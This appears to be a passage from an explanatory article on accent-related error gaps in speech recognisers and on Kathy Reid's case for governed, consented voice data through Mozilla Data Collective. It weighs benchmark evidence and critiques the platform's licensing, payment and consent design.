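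The study makes the gaps look larger than most speakers would experience, because the researchers chose the worst accent in each set, from as many as 22. Whisper and MMS come from different companies with different aims, so the drop from one to the other does not show that either company's own product got worse. But people choosing a recogniser must pick from these products, and the newest may be worse for them. The study also supports Reid's view that more data alone will not solve the problem, since four years of larger models and datasets did not reliably close the gap.

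### Accented English in 2026

The best current systems do fairly well on accented English but still make more mistakes on it. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tested 40 systems on about 17 hours of private recordings. The ten best had these error rates:

| Recordings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Native English | 4.38% | 6.96% |
| Second-language English | 6.58% | 12.96% |
| Speech over music | 2.63% | 3.96% |
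| Speech over noise | 12.46% | 19.51% |

Among selected systems, the gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, so the choice of product can matter a great deal to a second-language speaker. The same benchmark found a smaller gap between standard American English and all other regional accents combined, because averaging easy native accents with harder non-native ones again hid the worst results.

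Error rates also differ widely among non-native speakers, so a single figure for "non-native English" hides the differences between groups. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) tested two recognisers on clean recordings of people reading English. Both had their lowest error rates for native speakers of Hindi and their highest for native speakers of Vietnamese. For one recogniser, those rates were 2.4% and 18.1%.

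New tests continue to cover accents that earlier ones missed. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that every open model it tested did substantially worse on Nepali speakers than on LibriSpeech. The comparison exaggerates the effect of accent if the Nepali recordings were also noisier or otherwise harder than LibriSpeech's clean audiobooks. More than half of the 57 participants worked in engineering or technology, and three quarters belonged to the Brahmin and Chhetri castes. They were not typical of Nepal, so the results may be a poor guide to how well the models recognize other Nepali speakers.

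### Does the training data cause the gaps?

Reid told the ANU School of Cybernetics she "speculated" that Whisper was trained on little Scottish- or Asian-accented English. She could not be sure, because OpenAI is guarded about where its training data came from. Without that information, nobody can check whether the accents Whisper transcribes badly were rare in the data.

Researchers can check this with a model whose training data is public. In 2021 a team used Common Voice recordings labelled by accent to test a recogniser trained on 44,500 hours of English audiobooks. It did best on the accents most common in the audiobooks, as Reid's explanation predicts, though the correlation could have other causes and the model is now outdated.

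Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence, because it changes the training data and shows whether the errors change too. Engineers train an existing recogniser further on a smaller set of recordings that resemble the speech it will handle. Fine-tuning on PAREDA, a 2026 dataset of research discussions in accented English, significantly reduced error rates. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish classes, cites earlier work in which fine-tuning Whisper on spontaneous non-native English also cut its errors substantially.

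These results show that suitable data can reduce the errors, which is what matters most to a company deciding what to do. They are weaker evidence that missing accents caused the errors, because a recogniser fine-tuned on research discussions learns technical vocabulary and the habits of conversation as well as accents. To isolate the effect of accent, researchers would have to fine-tune a second copy on similar discussions between speakers of a common accent and compare the two. A lower error rate can also be misleading for language learners, because a recogniser may silently correct their mistakes, making the transcript less useful to a teacher who wants to see what a student said.

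How well a recogniser serves speakers with different accents depends on how engineers use the recordings as well as on the mix of accents in them. *Beyond WER* cites an experiment in which researchers got better results by training a small add-on for each accent than by adjusting the whole recogniser. But with separate add-ons, a person or program must identify each speaker's accent, which creates a risk of profiling.

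In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, speech rate had the largest effect on accuracy, with more errors on faster speech. But recognisers still did worse on marginalised varieties when people spoke at similar speeds, and slowing down did not reliably help speakers with the strongest accents.

The speaker's first language also affects accuracy. A 2022 test of the transcription service Otter found that it was less accurate on English spoken by people whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin, and that this effect was separate from whether Otter supported their variety of English. Thai and Vietnamese are also tonal, which fits Reid's result for Thai accents and the high error rates for Vietnamese speakers. Training data could still matter, but giving each accent an equal share of it would not produce equal accuracy if some accents need more examples than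 others.

Recording quality is a more serious problem for Reid's own test. In the *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* results, background noise raised error rates more than a second-language accent did. Common Voice volunteers record at home on whatever equipment they have. If Malaysian volunteers used cheaper microphones or recorded in noisier rooms than Australians, part of the difference Reid found would come from recording conditions. She could check this by comparing recordings with similar noise levels, but she does not mention doing so in her summaries.

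Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, compared speech recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better, so some of this speech is probably hard to make out even for native listeners. The study is preliminary, though, and did not cover accented English.

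A tie with human listeners doesn't rule out Reid's explanation either, because people also understand best the kinds of speech they have heard most. A Dutch adult who rarely talks to small children has a gap in experience much like a recogniser's. But people seem to need far less experience than recognisers do. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes a study in which some recognisers matched or beat human listeners in noise, but only after training on vastly more speech than a person needs to learn a comparable skill.

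## From more data to governed data, 2025 to 2026

Larger datasets can leave gaps in accuracy, partly because collecting more speech from the same sources may not change each group's share of the data. Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of speech, 500 of them (5%) from older women. If it doubles its collection from the same sources, it will have 1,000 hours from older women out of 20,000, which is still 5%. The recogniser will probably improve for older women, because it will have twice as many examples of their speech. But everyone else will have gained 9,500 hours, and older women's recordings will carry no more weight in training than before.

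If the company instead recorded only older women, it could raise their share to 20% with 1,875 more hours, because (500 + 1,875) / (10,000 + 1,875) = 0.2. That is less than a fifth of the 10,000 hours it needed to double the collection.

These numbers are invented, but Reid did single out older women when she told State Library Victoria whose voices were missing. A company can record them only if they agree to take part, so it has to give them a reason to. Reid complains that AI companies have mostly avoided this by scraping, or using software to copy material from websites in bulk. She says they take the material without permission and return none of the value to the people who made it.

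One of her examples is Trove, the National Library of Australia's free online collection. According to Reid, developers scraped it to build AI models, and the institutions whose work went into it got nothing back. Libraries and museums also have to spend time keeping scrapers off their websites. She adds that scraping concentrates power, because only a few companies can gather data at the scale large models require. These are mainly arguments about fairness, and they would hold even if scraped data produced a recogniser that worked equally well for everyone.

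### "The Token Wars"

Reid set out the wider argument in "The Token Wars", a talk she first gave in January 2025, before Mozilla Data Collective opened. Language models are trained on text split into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and learn to predict which token comes next. In her abstract, Reid argues that whoever obtains the most tokens can generally train the best model, so AI companies collect all they can while the owners of the material try to stop them.

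She coined the term "alateral damage" for the distant, unintended consequences of this conflict, and later described a possible example to State Library Victoria. Common Crawl is a non-profit that gives away copies of much of the web, and developers of open models depend on it. Many websites now block its software because they object to AI training, so the fight against scraping also hurts people who want an alternative to the big companies.

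Reid draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. These resources are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Reid says that tokens are rivalrous too, although a recording, unlike a fish, can be copied without being used up. As evidence, she cites a shortage of new tokens and model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse. On this reading, AI companies damage the supply by filling the web with machine-made text and making human writing harder to find, which is closer to polluting a lake than to overfishing it. People's willingness to share fits the word "rivalrous" better, because one company's scraping can make an owner withdraw material from everyone.

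Reid calls the moment when human-made tokens were most available "Peak Token", and believes it has passed. She calls the period that follows, in which low-quality AI output fills the web, the "slopocene", according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Token Wars*. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, a colleague's talk that credits her for the research, puts the public web at 60 to 160 trillion tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5 training data at an estimated 114 trillion.

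These figures do not establish a peak. The range is so wide that 114 trillion tokens could be almost twice the public web or less than three quarters of it. People also keep writing and talking, so the amount of human material grows even if its share of the web falls. Language models have kept improving quickly since Reid gave the talk, so any shortage has not yet stopped progress.

The argument also applies unevenly to speech. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have hardly been recorded, so their data cannot have peaked. Developers cannot get speech in these languages by scraping, which gives the speakers some bargaining power. Reid concludes that rare and precious data deserves strong protection for cultural, social and historical reasons. The ANU School of Cybernetics also mentions a blog post by Reid about a "speculative OpenAI hardware device" that the token wars might produce.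 If such a device had a microphone, it could collect everyday conversation that is not on the web.

### Voice cloning and the limits of a public-domain licence

Reid had wanted limits on open voice data since early 2023, when Common Voice contributors began to worry about voice cloning. Mozilla releases their recordings under CC0, which places them in the public domain. This seemed safe when a convincing synthetic voice required many hours of clean studio recordings from one person. Then Microsoft announced VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio.

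In the forum thread *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?* (TTS is text-to-speech, or synthetic voice production), Reid argued that what people could do with the data had changed, though the data itself had not. Mozilla could not easily forbid voice cloning because CC0 allows almost any use. She proposed turning Common Voice into a data trust, a body that looks after data according to its contributors' wishes. A volunteer could allow speech recognition alone or synthetic voices as well. Users of the data would have to comply with these choices, which the trust would "(somehow)" enforce.

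The contributor who started the thread had recruited hundreds of people and feared their voices would end up in sex bots or animated pornography. Another contributor replied that synthetic voices have great benefits, since blind people use them to operate computers. He added that Common Voice may be the only suitable data in some languages. He distinguished cloning one person's voice from blending many voices into a new one, and supported Reid's idea of letting each volunteer choose.

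A simpler remedy would have been to remove the code that links all the clips by one speaker, so that nobody could easily gather enough of a single voice. But researchers need that code to check datasets for bias. Removing it would also have done little against software that needs only a few seconds of speech.

Mozilla did not turn Common Voice into a trust. In her 2026 lecture, Reid suggested federated learning as another approach for the most sensitive recordings, such as children's speech, which could be misused to create synthetic children's voices. In federated learning, the recordings stay with their owners, who train the model on their own computers and send back only the changes to it. Reid said her team was looking at this method.

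### How Mozilla Data Collective works

Mozilla Data Collective released an early version in September 2025 and launched formally that November. In May 2026, Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that the platform had become a separate British company, with up to $10 million from the foundation. By then, more than 190 vetted organisations were sharing over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages. Reid counted 16,000 users and 53,000 downloads in March. She is describing her employer's product, although she proposed a data trust more than two years before it.

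Some of the datasets cover kinds of speech that wouldn't appear in a list of languages. For example, Mozilla Data Collective offers 35 hours of people in Miami mixing Spanish and English, which is one answer to Reid's question "which Spanish?"

The owner of a dataset decides who may use it and for what. An owner can choose a standard open licence or write a new one, perhaps limiting use to research, and can now approve each downloader. But owners must also enforce these terms. In its terms for data providers, Mozilla Data Collective (2025) reserves the right to monitor how people use a dataset but accepts no duty to do so. If a small language group suspected a large AI company of breaking its licence, Mozilla could close the company's account, but the group would have to pursue any legal claim itself.

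This is a weakness by Ostrom's standards, since she found that people in lasting commons usually watched for rule-breakers and penalised those they caught. The platform has other defences, such as watermarks and tags that can identify who downloaded a copy, but a representative conceded in Entrepreneur UK's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* that none of this eliminates the risk of bad actors.

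The platform also limits owners' control over their data. By default, an owner who stores a dataset there gives the platform an exclusive licence to host it, and must opt out to put a copy elsewhere.

The platform also uses what Reid calls "slow consent". People are used to ticking a box without reading the terms, so the website is designed to make them stop and think. However, this applies to people who download data, not to the speakers whose voices are in it. Mozilla relies on the owner to promise that the speakers gave every consent the law requires.

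Payments started later than the launch publicity suggested. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) described a system in which owners set a price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays Mozilla another 5%. But the provider terms from two weeks later state that Mozilla did not yet handle payments. Paid datasets began on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*.

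The money goes to the dataset's owner, who may not be the person speaking. Only verified organisations can sell data, according to Pangeanic, a company among the first to join. An organisation may share its fees with the speakers, or may have paid them when it made the recordings, but "100 percent to the owner" does not guarantee that the speakers receive anything.

Mozilla Data Collective requires a datasheet for every dataset, as Reid and Williams had recommended for sharing sites. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data is created, shared* (2025) says these datasheets cover intended uses, the regions and industries the data suits, and how to credit its source. It does not mention speakers' accents and ages or the dataset's limitations among their contents, which were the gaps Reid and Williams had found. Mozilla does not guarantee that a dataset is accurate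 or complete.

### The new route to Common Voice

Mozilla has distributed Common Voice only through the new platform since October 2025, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Anyone who wants the dataset must open an account and accept the terms. Mozilla has emptied at least one of its older copies on Hugging Face and now sends visitors to the platform. Mozilla had first announced a smaller change. In mid-2025, Mozilla Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* told volunteers that old versions would stay on the Common Voice website.

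The recordings are still free, and the existing datasets keep their CC0 licence, which makes the new terms hard to apply to them. In its terms for downloaders, Mozilla Data Collective (2025) forbids people from hosting a dataset elsewhere unless its licence allows it, and CC0 does. Someone who gets a copy from another website has never agreed to Mozilla's terms, so the problem that Reid identified in 2023 remains for every recording already in the public domain.

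### Data as a supply chain

Reid compares training data to coffee. A customer in a Melbourne café can get reasonably clear answers about where the beans, soy milk and water came from, but someone who asks about the data behind ChatGPT or Claude cannot. Reid wants people to be able to find out where training data came from, what developers did to it, who consented, and who gained from it. She hopes users will then choose AI products the way they choose Fairtrade chocolate.

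The comparison fits a model's inputs better than its outputs. A roaster can keep one farm's beans separate, whereas training mixes the influence of every recording. Reid said in her lecture that it is very difficult to trace how one item of data affects a model. A developer could therefore list its sources and pay for each, but could not easily pay a royalty whenever an answer draws on a particular book. Reid says authors and libraries are missing this kind of payment.

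She sees support for this idea in "AS42001", the Australian version of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. She says that a large part of it concerns the origin of data. That is an overstatement, because the standard covers an organisation's whole system for managing AI, including risk assessment and staff responsibilities as well as the origin of data. Meeting the standard shows that an organisation has procedures in place, but not that the people in its recordings agreed to be there. Still, a clear record of where its data came from would help a company seeking certification, and Mozilla Data Collective promotes this as a benefit to its customers.

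For Indigenous data, Reid relies on the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. She says scraping "bulldozes" them. She also admits the principles are hard to follow, because protocols vary between communities in the same country, and colonisation has left some collections with no surviving family to consult.

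Mozilla's system makes this harder because it gives control to whoever holds the rights to a dataset. A museum may own a recording of a community's ceremony while the community has no legal claim to it. CARE would give the community authority over the recording. The platform lets a trust or co-operative govern a dataset, so a museum could share or hand over control, but it would have to choose to.

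### Australia's voluntary rules

Reid wants the law to require disclosure of where data comes from. She told State Library Victoria that Australia had planned stronger legislation on this and then retreated to voluntary guardrails, which carry no penalties. She said this was her own opinion and that Mozilla had no official position.

Her account is broadly right. In September 2024 the Australian government published ten voluntary guardrails, under which organisations would manage the origin of their data and share information about that data along the supply chain. It also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. In October 2025 it condensed the voluntary guardrails into six practices, and in its National AI Plan that December it relied mainly on existing laws instead of the proposed mandatory guardrails. Much of what Reid wants was therefore already in official guidance, but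 organisations were not required to follow it.

She is less accurate on copyright. In her lecture she said copyright law allows wholesale scraping because it has not kept up with the technology. Australia has no general copyright exception for training AI, and the government ruled one out in October 2025. However, many of the models Australians use are trained in other countries, where the law may be more permissive.

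### Helping the large companies

After Reid's lecture, an audience member asked whether platforms like hers help the big AI companies, which would still control people's labour and information. The audience member was referring to Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. Reid answered "partially yes, and partially no". She said that smaller developers can hardly compete now because they need so much data, and that the platform could force large companies to pay for what they currently scrape. She added that it "may not work", but that people should try a different system.

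"Force" is too strong a word, because a company that can scrape a website for free has little reason to buy the same material from Mozilla unless a court or a technical barrier stops it. The platform has more leverage over material that is not online, such as unpublished oral histories. Even then, a sale gives the large company better data, so the questioner's concern remains. Data owners who share that concern can refuse to sell to such companies. Mozilla does not intend to keep them out, and Reid said it was in talks with "a lot of big players". The platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the aim is to connect developers with overlooked communities, not necessarily to compete with large data brokers.

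### The case for open data

Others who share Reid's concern for ethics want more openness. In *Without Open Data, there is no Ethical Machine Learning*, the abstract of a 2023 conference talk, Staples worried that companies such as Reddit and Twitter were restricting access to their data. She called maintaining large open datasets "often a thankless act" but a necessary investment.

Reid's own research supports this view. She could test Whisper on different accents because Common Voice was open to anyone, and outsiders could not have run that test if each owner had been able to refuse them. An owner with a flawed dataset may also have a reason to turn away researchers looking for bias.

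Reid has not answered Staples directly, but she does not reject open data outright. Her talk was subtitled "Why not everything should be open", and she accepts that some organisations exist to share freely. Her best counterargument is that openness can lead people to close off their data, as when websites that once tolerated Common Crawl began to block it because they got nothing in return. But volunteers have recorded thousands of hours of Catalan and Pashto for the public domain. They expected technology in their own language, which suggests that people will still give data away if they can see how their community will benefit.

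### Developers who cannot pay

Prices could shut out developers who rely on free datasets, whom Reid and Williams called Scavengers. Reid has not addressed this in her talks on the platform. She told State Library Victoria that owners will be able to charge more for data that is larger, better or "more niche". Recordings of rare accents are niche, so the data most useful for closing accuracy gaps could become the most expensive.

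Owners can reduce this problem by charging companies and giving researchers and small developers free access, which the platform allows but does not require. Non-commercial licences can also exclude people. When the platform had just over 470 datasets, its home page showed twelve, and four of those barred commercial use. The four included Saraiki text, which a start-up could not use in a Saraiki translation product without a separate agreement.

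### Consent, payment and accuracy

It is also unclear whether consent and payment make recognisers more accurate. Reid has not claimed that they do so by themselves, or said how large an effect she expects. A recogniser learns the same thing from a recording whether or not the speaker agreed to it. Payment would improve accuracy for an accent only if it changed which recordings exist, for example by funding the 1,875 hours from older women in the case above. If buyers paid only for more of the speech they already use, each group's share of the data would stay the same.

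Giving speakers control over their recordings could even widen the gaps. If older women withdrew consent for half of their recordings in the original 10,000 hours, their share of the data would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, and the recogniser would probably understand them less accurately. On Reid's view of consent, they would still be entitled to withdraw, and the company would have to offer them a better reason to stay.
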